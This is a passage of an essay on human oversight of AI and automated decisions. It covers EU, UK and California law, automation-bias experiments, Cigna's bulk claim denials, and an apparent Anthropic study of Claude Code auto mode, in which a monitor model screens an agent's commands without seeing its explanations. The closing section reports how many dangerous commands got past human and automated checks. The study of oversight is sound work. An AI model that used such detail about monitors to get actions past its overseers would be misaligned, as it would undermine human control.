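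Because the rule covers only "solely" automated decisions, an organisation could avoid it by adding a person who agrees with everything. European data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in guidance adopted in 2018. They took the view that a decision is still solely automated if somebody routinely applies the machine's results without any actual influence on the outcome.

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a related tactic in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores, which estimate how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in broad terms how it calculated scores,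 but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

If that had been right, OQ would have had no way to get an explanation. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain an automated decision because it hadn't made one, and the lender couldn't have explained the score because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates it. The court avoided this gap by reading "decision" broadly enough to include the score. It noted that SCHUFA produced the score automatically and that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. Article 22 therefore applies to the company that calculates a score when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court also said Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person affected doesn't invoke it.

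A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends heavily on the facts, because the score counted as a decision based on the German court's finding about how lenders behaved. The judges didn't say how often lenders must follow a score before they count as drawing on it "strongly". A lender that approved half of its low-scoring applicants after properly reviewing their finances could fairly argue that its staff were making the decisions.

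The Dublin clerk follows the system every time, which goes further than "almost all cases". Her case differs from OQ's because one office both runs the system and sends the letter. Claimants at least know whom to ask, so part of the court's reasoning does not apply. But the office can hardly count her presence as human involvement if she has no influence on the result. It would then need a law authorising automated decisions, and the CJEU held that such a law must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and challenge the decision.

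The office would also have to supply the proof, because the GDPR makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply. Evidence that the clerk reliably catches planted errors would help much more than a record of 50,000 approvals.

The July 2026 regulation amends the AI Act and the EU's rules on aviation and machinery, but it doesn't change Article 22 or any other part of the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed rewording Article 22 in a separate bill. Under the proposed wording, a company could automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

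### The UK's test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's finances, health, behaviour or other characteristics. Ministers can also specify by regulation that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

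Parliament also changed the consequences of failing the test. *Rethinking creative fairness under the UK's new automated decision-making rules*, a post on a law blog, describes the old article as a "near-total ban" on significant decisions made without a person. Organisations may now make most such decisions if they provide safeguards, although stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Samiul Huq (2026) in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*. Under them, an organisation has to tell people about such a decision, hear what they have to say about it, and let them challenge it and have a person step in.

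Those safeguards don't apply when a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. A housing office in Leeds therefore has a reason to say that its clerk's approval is meaningful, since it then has fewer duties to claimants under these rules. A claimant could be better off if the office admitted that nobody had really looked at her file, because the safeguards could then apply.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, tries to prevent such claims. It says a person's involvement must be active and not "just a token gesture or 'rubber stamp'". The ICO mainly asks whether someone can exercise real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Even a careful review doesn't meet this test if it happens after the decision letter has gone out. The ICO published draft guidance on the new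 rules on 31 March 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton.

Many organisations seem to fall short of meaningful human involvement without intending to. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Keystone Law (2026), another firm, quotes the ICO's main finding that many employers using such tools are probably relying on solely automated decisions, many of them without realising it. Thirty employers are too few for a reliable national rate, but in a draft impact assessment the ICO (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

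In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for tougher rules in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee said in its announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026), that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not sufficient. Tom Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, explains in *Human rights in the loop* (2026) that under the committee's standard, the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

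The government had two months to respond to these recommendations. Privacy International reports in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed without any commitments.

The Leeds clerk might pass a lenient reading of the ICO's question, because she has a working button and permission to press it. She would probably fail the committee's standard, since 72 seconds leave little time to form her own view. The ICO also insists on active involvement, which counts against her, but her record doesn't quite settle whether she meets that requirement. She might, for instance, influence results by sending incomplete files back before the system drafts anything. That wouldn't be recorded as an override, so an investigator would have to watch her work.

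Even if the clerk passes, a British court could still examine how the office came to rely on the system. The main case is from the 1970s, when a newly elected council in Tameside decided to keep its grammar schools. The education secretary ordered it to replace them as planned because he doubted that it could select pupils in time. He knew that teachers had threatened not to cooperate, but he hadn't found out whether the council could manage without them. The House of Lords ruled against him. A public authority must take reasonable steps to get the information it needs, though judges will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient.

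Samiul Huq argues that when an AI system materially influences a decision, this duty should cover whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. He thinks the existing standard can accommodate this, while the legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that the standard is demanding enough. Huq is arguing about how judges should develop the law, so an office can't yet treat his view as settled. But the clerk cannot find out in 72 seconds whether the system misreads redundancy pay, and his argument rightly directs attention to her managers, who could have checked before they bought it.

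### A decision reserved for a doctor

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is narrower and covers one kind of decision in health insurance. Before paying for a treatment, insurers often review whether it is medically necessary, and many use software to help. Under SB 1120, the software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the specific clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary.

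The law also requires this person to review and consider the recommendation of the doctor who requested the treatment, as well as the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The insurer's software must also use information about the individual patient, and may not rely solely on data about a group.

An unlicensed clerk who signed 400 such denials a day would break the rule with the first one. A doctor would be qualified, but at that rate she would have 72 seconds to review and consider three kinds of information about each patient. It is hard to see how she could do that. The case against her wouldn't depend on whether she had ever overridden the software, because an inspector could compare the length of the medical records with the time she had them open.

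This problem would not arise if the 400 decisions were approvals, because SB 1120 lets insurers use software alone to approve treatment. The law therefore directs doctors' time to the decisions that can leave a patient without treatment. It also avoids Aziz Huq's worry that wealthier people may be more likely to appeal, because every patient facing a denial on these grounds gets a doctor's review, whether or not they complain. The drawback is that software can approve treatment a patient doesn't need without anyone noticing.

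### Who is liable when oversight fails

| Law | Who must be the human | What that person must be able to do | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Someone with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Understand, monitor, interpret, override and stop the system | The provider for the design, the deployer for staffing and monitoring |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not specified | Actually influence the result | The organisation responsible for the decision, which may be the one that calculates a score |
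| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Not specified in the Act; the regulator expects competence and authority | Influence the decision before it takes effect | The organisation responsible for the decision |
| California, SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other competent licensed health professional | Review the request, the medical history and the patient's circumstances | The insurer |

All four laws assume that a suitable person can oversee AI properly if the organisation sets up the role well, an assumption Ben Green disputes. The laws differ in the consequences when oversight fails. Under the AI Act and SB 1120, failing to provide proper oversight is itself a breach. A company that breaches Article 14 or 26 of the AI Act will face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, though each EU country decides how far to fine its own public bodies. In California,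 the state regulator can penalise a health plan, and the plan commits a crime if it wilfully violates the law.

Under data protection law, by contrast, ineffective human review is not itself a breach. The decision simply counts as solely automated, and the organisation breaks the law only if it has ignored the rules for such decisions. The Dublin office would be breaking the law unless a statute authorised what it was doing. The Leeds office could usually remove the clerk from routine approvals, tell claimants that software had made the decision, and provide a person for anyone who contested it. This would be more honest than the present arrangement and might give claimants a better chance of having somebody read their files.

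Someone harmed by a breach of data protection law can seek compensation from the organisation responsible. The AI Act contains no such right, so a woman in Dublin who was wrongly refused a benefit couldn't recover her lost rent money under Article 26 alone. She would have to appeal the decision or rely on the GDPR or national law.

None of these rules makes the clerk liable for the mistakes she approved. Her employer could still discipline her for them, so she may become a moral crumple zone inside the office even though the law holds the organisation responsible.

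Responsibility can also shift between organisations. The Joint Committee on Human Rights says British law makes it far too easy for powerful developers to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. If the Leeds clerk approves bad drafts because her screen doesn't show the payslips, the council is responsible for the decisions, although it may be unable to redesign the screen. Article 14 would require the developer to design a screen that allowed her to do the job.

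## How well people catch AI errors

A well-designed screen can put the payslip beside the draft, but the caseworker still has to notice when the two don't match. Researchers usually measure how often people catch such errors by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they accept the wrong advice.

In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict what criminal defendants would do if a court released them before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted better than those who didn't, but worse than the algorithm on its own. They were also poor judges of the algorithm's accuracy and their own. The participants were laypeople, so professionals might do better.

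### Errors that professionals miss

Medicine suits this kind of experiment because researchers can use recordings and scans whose correct diagnosis they already know. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues recruited 48 people whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each classified 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal, with suggestions from an AI system that had supposedly scored 96 per cent in testing. The researchers had edited the suggestions so that nine of the first ten were right, then six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording from the one in the headphones, which gave participants an extra clue that something was wrong.

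Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. In the last block, the system always suggested the wrong one of two possible answers, so participants accepted a wrong suggestion 42 per cent of the time. Anyone who had realised this could have scored 100 per cent by always choosing the other answer. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

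Half of the participants had to classify each recording themselves before seeing the system's suggestion, and could then change their answer. Their first answers didn't become significantly less accurate during the experiment, so the recordings hadn't become harder. These participants could still hear the difference, but they changed correct answers when the system disagreed.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight. The person and the system together should do better than the system alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. The participants failed the first standard in the first block, scoring 81 per cent with a system that scored 90. In the later blocks they beat the system but did worse than people who classified the recordings without help.

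Participants had no patient to examine, and few real systems would fall from 90 per cent to zero within 40 cases. A slower failure might be harder to notice. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, doubts that a credit officer who approves an AI agent's work fifty times a day would do better than doctors who knew they were in an experiment. That is a guess, but it is supported by the fact that the doctors could replay each recording as often as they liked, which a clerk with 72 seconds per file can't do.

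An earlier experiment found even larger effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

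Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists, the figures were 81 and 25 per cent. Even very experienced radiologists, at 82 and 46 per cent, got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion* notes that the system was simulated, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI, and its figures may not apply to a real product.

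Experience seems to help more in some tasks than in others. It made no difference in the heart-sound trial, but it appeared to protect very experienced readers completely in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers judged the scans with these false alarms unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. Because the study had only nine readers, it is weak evidence that experts are immune to AI errors.

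### Following advice and resisting it

In these experiments, people trusted the machine too much. The Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending, which the EDPS used as evidence about overseers' intentions, also shows people trusting it too little. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) had 528 members of the public do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then asked 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between 12 pairs of these people as job or loan applicants. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done more sums or repaid more money.

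One group of professionals decided alone. A second saw grades from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. A third saw grades from a "generic" system that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers warned this third group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

The warning seems to have done little good. People who decided alone tended to favour women. Those who used the fair system showed no such preference, while those who used the generic system discriminated against women. The fair system did not reduce bias based on nationality.

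The professionals picked up some of the systems' bias, yet they also ignored much of the useful advice. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following either system. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. In follow-up interviews, participants said they needed more guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never learned how their decisions had turned out.

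Distrust of a machine can also make people more careful. Some breast-screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed a human first reader with those who followed an AI system. After a wrong first reading, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI. But the AI raised more false alarms, and final accuracy was 81 per cent with the AI as first reader and 85 per cent with a human.

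### Teams of people and AI

People can be too trusting or too sceptical of AI, so it helps to know how they do on average. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the experiments resemble output review fairly closely.

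Vaccaro and colleagues report the results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points lower.

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
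| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI therefore helped people, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. They did better together on creative tasks, such as writing text or making images. That gain might be due to chance, since its confidence interval includes zero, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions, which would include approving or rejecting a draft, was statistically significant.

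The last two rows matter most for oversight. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI system was 73 per cent accurate at two different tasks. People were better than the system at classifying pictures of birds, with 81 per cent accuracy, and people and the system together reached 90 per cent. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent accurate with the system, which was worse than the system alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

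If so, human review will tend to help least where the AI is strongest. AI systems have improved greatly since June 2023, and they may now do as well as people or better on many tasks where people used to be better.

The meta-analysis doesn't show that an office should dismiss its reviewers, though. The experiments varied so much that their average result is a poor guide to any particular job. An office may also not know whether its system or its staff would do better alone. And most measures of accuracy count all errors equally. A caseworker who slightly lowers overall accuracy could still be worth employing if she prevents a few evictions and her own mistakes cost the office only a few pounds each.

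### When people and AI disagree

The best evidence for human review comes from hospitals, where radiologists use AI products on real patients. One study examined 32,501 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. According to RT, a trade magazine for respiratory therapists, the AI software and the radiologists agreed on 97.8 per cent of the scans. But the software missed 15 per cent of the confirmed cases, and the radiologists found them. Agreement was high despite these misses because most of the scans showed no clot.

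The radiologists were also usually right when they disagreed with the software. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*, a news article about an early presentation of the study, reports that the software was correct in 23 per cent of the disagreements, so the radiologists were right in about three-quarters.

People aren't always right when they disagree with AI. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* found that radiologists were right in nearly all such disagreements about children with brittle bones, but it counted only cases in which most of a group of radiologists disagreed with the AI, and a majority is likely to be more reliable than one person. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* looked at individual radiologists who could consult AI when they wished. They were 93.4 per cent accurate,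 while the AI alone was 94.1 per cent accurate, and the paper's figures imply that the radiologists were right in 68 of 144 disagreements. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, junior radiologists who disagreed with the AI were wrong two-thirds of the time.

| Task | Disagreements | People were right |
|---|---|---|
| Lung clots | About 700 | 77% |
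| Fractures in children with brittle bones | 86 | 88% |
| Fractures in injured patients | 144 | 47% |
| Mammograms, consultants | 319 | 45% |
| Mammograms, junior radiologists | 838 | 33% |

A low override rate, like the one in Poland's job centres, can therefore occur with very different results. Suppose two housing offices each process 1,000 drafts and change 20 of them, an override rate of 2 per cent. In the first office, the system got 20 drafts wrong and the caseworkers corrected all of them, so no wrong decisions went out. In the second, the system got 100 drafts wrong. The caseworkers corrected 10 of these and wrongly changed 10 drafts that had been right, so 100 wrong decisions went out.

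Checking the disagreements would reveal the second office's 10 bad overrides, but not the 90 mistakes that its caseworkers approved. The same limit applies to the lung-clot figures, because a clot that both the software and the radiologist missed doesn't show up as a disagreement. To find such mistakes, an organisation also has to check a sample of the cases in which the person and the software agreed.

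A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists through 117,063 scans for lung clots. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the AI flagged in their first year with it, and 12 per cent by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that the radiologists may have learned that the system was usually right, or may have begun to defer to it without checking. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same while each radiologist's monthly scans nearly doubled. This is reassuring, but death rates are a crude way to detect missed clots.

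The researchers also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's alerts, as a rough sign of attention. Radiologists who did this for 8 per cent of alerts and those who did it for 45 per cent both agreed with 81 per cent of the clots that the AI flagged. Although their agreement rates were the same, some were probably bypassing the system while others were checking it closely. Doctors may also have a legal reason to agree with AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that those who disagree are more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

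### Why errors get through

Automation bias is the usual explanation for missed errors. Researchers first described it in aviation, and eye tracking has since shown part of how it works. In AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists typically detected 71 per cent of cancers, but only 39 per cent when the AI had missed them. They looked at those images less often and for less time. At least some of them seem to have stopped searching early, rather than looking carefully and reaching the wrong conclusion. A caseworker who glances at a draft marked "approved" and never opens the payslips would make the same mistake.

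A related problem is anchoring, where the first answer people see pulls their own judgement towards it. Anchoring can't fully explain the results of the heart-sound trial, because half of the participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. Schlicker and colleagues found that these participants lost confidence in their first answers sooner than they lost trust in the system, although their answers were as accurate as before. They tentatively suggest that participants may have doubted themselves rather than the AI when they disagreed with it.

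A more accurate system can also make errors harder to catch, because more of a reviewer's suspicions turn out to be false alarms. Suppose a caseworker becomes suspicious of 80 per cent of wrong drafts and 5 per cent of right ones. If 30 per cent of drafts are wrong, as in the main part of the mammogram experiment, 87 per cent of her suspicions are justified. If only 1 per cent are wrong, just 14 per cent of her suspicions are justified, even though she is as good at spotting errors as before. She may reasonably conclude that her doubts aren't worth pursuing, and then the remaining errors go through.

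In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted that even highly motivated people can't stay alert for more than about half an hour when watching for something that hardly ever happens. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where automation had taken over the routine work and left people to watch for faults and deal with them. The main irony was that handling a fault takes more skill than usual, but operators who rarely take over lose their skills through lack of practice.

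Something like this may already be happening in medicine. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before they started using AI, but in only 22.4 per cent of the patients they later examined without it. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload might explain some of the fall.

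Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in 2026 that overseeing AI agents likewise degrades the overseer. If they are right, an office can't assume its reviewers will stay as good as they were when appointed. A caseworker who calculated housing benefit by hand for ten years may spot a strange income figure at once, but she could get slower at it after a few years of approving drafts. Her successor may never have done the calculation by hand.

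### Remedies that researchers have tested

An obvious remedy for anchoring is to require people to form their own view first, which researchers call cognitive forcing. An earlier study by Buçinca and colleagues found that it could reduce overreliance on AI, but it didn't help in the heart-sound trial. In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the suggestion were 52 per cent accurate in their final answers, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the suggestion at the start. Taken alone, that gap could be due to chance, because each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely. The trial is therefore little evidence that the technique is harmful, and no evidence that it works for this task. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it may still help doctors keep their skills, though it takes extra time.

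Another approach is to tell people more about the AI's output. In an article by the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch proposed showing users how probable each output is and teaching them how the system reasons. Dratsch also thought it would help if users felt accountable for their own decisions. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, however, neither showing the AI's confidence nor explaining its output made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

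Explanations may be more useful to people who can find out whether the AI was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. A typical experiment gave people about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback on the correct answers. Only 10 papers included any feedback. When people received explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When people received both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (*g* = +0.30), but its uncertainty range included no effect.

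Feedback is a plausible remedy because people have to find out when a system is wrong to learn when to trust it. Berger and colleagues could follow people from one case to the next in three of the studies, and those people learned to side with a better AI when they had useful signals. But the comparison between studies shows only a correlation. No experiment in the set gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways.

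Most offices would also find this feedback hard to provide. A caseworker might learn that a refusal was wrong if the claimant appeals, perhaps months later, but she will rarely hear about a claim that she wrongly granted. The planted errors that Kasneci and Kasneci suggest for testing reviewers could partly help, because the office knows the right answer to every planted case and could tell the caseworker straight away whether she had caught the mistake. None of these studies tested that as training.

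Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers also watch for malfunctions across many cases, for example by tracking shifts in how often the system reports a condition. This can catch some faults, but it would have failed in the last block of their experiment. The system was wrong about all ten recordings but still labelled five abnormal, which was the correct number.

The participants' first answers would have been more informative. If those answers were 75 per cent accurate throughout, and people and the system made their mistakes independently, the first answers would have differed from about 30 per cent of the system's suggestions in the first block and 75 per cent in the last. A hospital that recorded doctors' answers before showing them the AI's could see a similar jump, even if most of the doctors then changed their minds.

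## Why human review does not scale

Most ways of making reviewers more careful take extra time on every case, such as asking doctors for their own answer before showing them the AI's. An organisation that wants a person to check every output of an AI system can run into three problems. One is volume, when there are more outputs than staff have time to read. Another is speed, when an output takes effect before anybody can react. The third is difficulty, when a reviewer has plenty of time but still can't tell whether the output is right.

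Hiring more reviewers helps with the volume of AI output. Holding each output until somebody approves it helps with the speed at which AI produces it, but gives the reviewers more to do. Neither measure does much to make difficult outputs easier to review.

### The arithmetic of volume

Two formulas cover most of the volume problem:

Reviewers needed = outputs per day × minutes per review ÷ working minutes per reviewer

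Errors that slip through = outputs × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a national benefits agency has an AI system that drafts 100,000 decisions a day, and a proper check takes three minutes. A reviewer who spends six hours a day checking can get through 120 drafts. The agency would need 834 reviewers (100,000 ÷ 120, rounded up), and more to cover holidays and sickness.

If 1 per cent of the drafts are wrong, there are 1,000 wrong drafts a day. Suppose the reviewers catch 13.6 per cent of them, the rate at which software testers stopped a dangerous command in an experiment described below. They stop 136, and the other 864 go out. Benefits reviewers might well do better. If they caught half, 500 would go out, but the agency would still need 834 people, because the first formula doesn't depend on how many errors they catch.

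Few agencies would hire 834 reviewers. More often, an agency starts with the staff it has and works out how much time they can spend on each draft. With 100 reviewers, this agency could spend 21.6 seconds on each draft. With 800 reviewers and a firm rule of three minutes per draft, it would fall behind by 4,000 drafts a day and have a backlog of 80,000 after 20 working days. Its managers would then be under pressure to relax the rule.

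A more accurate system reduces the harm but makes review less productive. At a 1 per cent error rate, the 834 reviewers spend about 37 hours of reading on each error they stop. At 0.1 per cent, they spend about 370 hours, assuming they remain as good at spotting errors. Each reviewer then sees a wrong draft about once every eight working days instead of slightly more than once a day, and people are bad at staying alert for something so rare.

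Reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of errors after an upgrade, because developers can most easily fix the mistakes that somebody has noticed, and those that remain tend to be harder to see. Suppose 600 of the agency's 1,000 daily errors are glaring, such as a missing digit in an income figure, and reviewers catch 20 per cent of them. The other 400 are subtle, such as redundancy pay that looks like a salary, and reviewers catch 4 per cent. An upgrade then removes nine-tenths of the glaring errors and a quarter of the subtle ones.

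| Type of error | Before the upgrade | Caught | After the upgrade | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaring | 600 | 120 | 60 | 12 |
| Subtle | 400 | 16 | 300 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 136 | 360 | 24 |

Claimants are much better off, since 336 wrong decisions go out each day instead of 864. But the share of errors that reviewers catch has halved, from 13.6 to 6.7 per cent, although they are no less careful than before. The agency still pays all 834 of them, and together they now stop 24 errors a day.

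### Cigna's bulk denials

Long before the current generation of AI, the American health insurer Cigna dealt with the volume problem by cutting review to almost nothing. Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, an investigation for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna used a program called PXDX to compare each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which it was covered. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the program marked the claim for denial, and doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters.

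Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At three minutes per claim, the work would have taken 15,000 hours, or roughly 60 doctors working full-time. At Cigna's pace, six people could sign all 100,000 drafts that the benefits agency produces each day.

Most of the claims were too small to justify the cost of a proper review. Former executives said that the ordinary process for a denial, in which a nurse and then a doctor reviewed the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. At $200 per review, reviewing those claims would have cost more than $3.5 million, which is more than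 the denials would have saved.

Cigna also estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, did so after Cigna called his $350 blood test medically unnecessary. The test had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read the records and found that the test had been justified, and Cigna eventually paid. The case wasn't especially difficult, since an outside doctor could settle it from the file.

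Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and denied nobody care, because the reviews took place after treatment. Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, then sued the company in federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, a medical magazine, they alleged that it had broken state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. In March 2025, North Dakota's legislature received a copy of the report as written testimony. By then California's SB 1120 was in force, and 1.2 seconds is too short for a doctor to consider a patient's medical history as that law requires.

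The Cigna case is evidence of what an organisation may do when the law requires a human decision but doesn't specify how long it should take, and when making each decision properly costs more than the decision is worth. It provides little evidence of how many errors a conscientious reviewer would catch at speed, because Cigna's doctors didn't try to read the files.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

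People who try to review everything face approval fatigue, which means they pay less attention as they approve many requests in a row. Users of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, know this problem well. By default, the agent used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. In auto mode, the automated alternative it introduced, another AI model reads each risky-looking action and either blocks or allows it. This model is shown the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

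In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and small-team users of Claude Code, after testing it against human reviewers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the main experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment built for the experiment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

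The testers blocked the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. Given the same commands, the automated check blocked 937, or 89 per cent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed the same however long the session was.

Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have blocked only 6 more commands than the check alone. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

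| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The human check alone blocks 143 dangerous commands, the automated check alone blocks 937 (89.0 per cent), and the two together block 943 (89.6 per cent). An organisation would have to interrupt its staff with every request to block those six more commands, and 110 dangerous commands would still get past both checks.

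The testers were also worse than usual at catching what the check had missed. They stopped 14.6 per cent of the commands it blocked, but only 5.2 per cent of those it allowed. If they had done equally well on both, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands the check allowed, rather than 6, and a difference that large is unlikely to be chance. The most likely explanation is that some commands were less obviously dangerous than others, to both people and software. If so, a person who reviews what a good automated check has allowed will mostly face the errors she is least able to catch.

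### What the experiment leaves open

The testers weren't working on their own projects. A developer whose own database is at risk knows more about it than a hired tester and has much more reason to care, so she may catch more than 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. She could also catch fewer, since nobody is evaluating her and she may approve hundreds of requests a day. The experiment can't show which is true. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the dangerous request at random, so part of the fall from 17 to 5 per cent might be due to differences between the testers who had long sessions and those who had short ones, rather than to fatigue.

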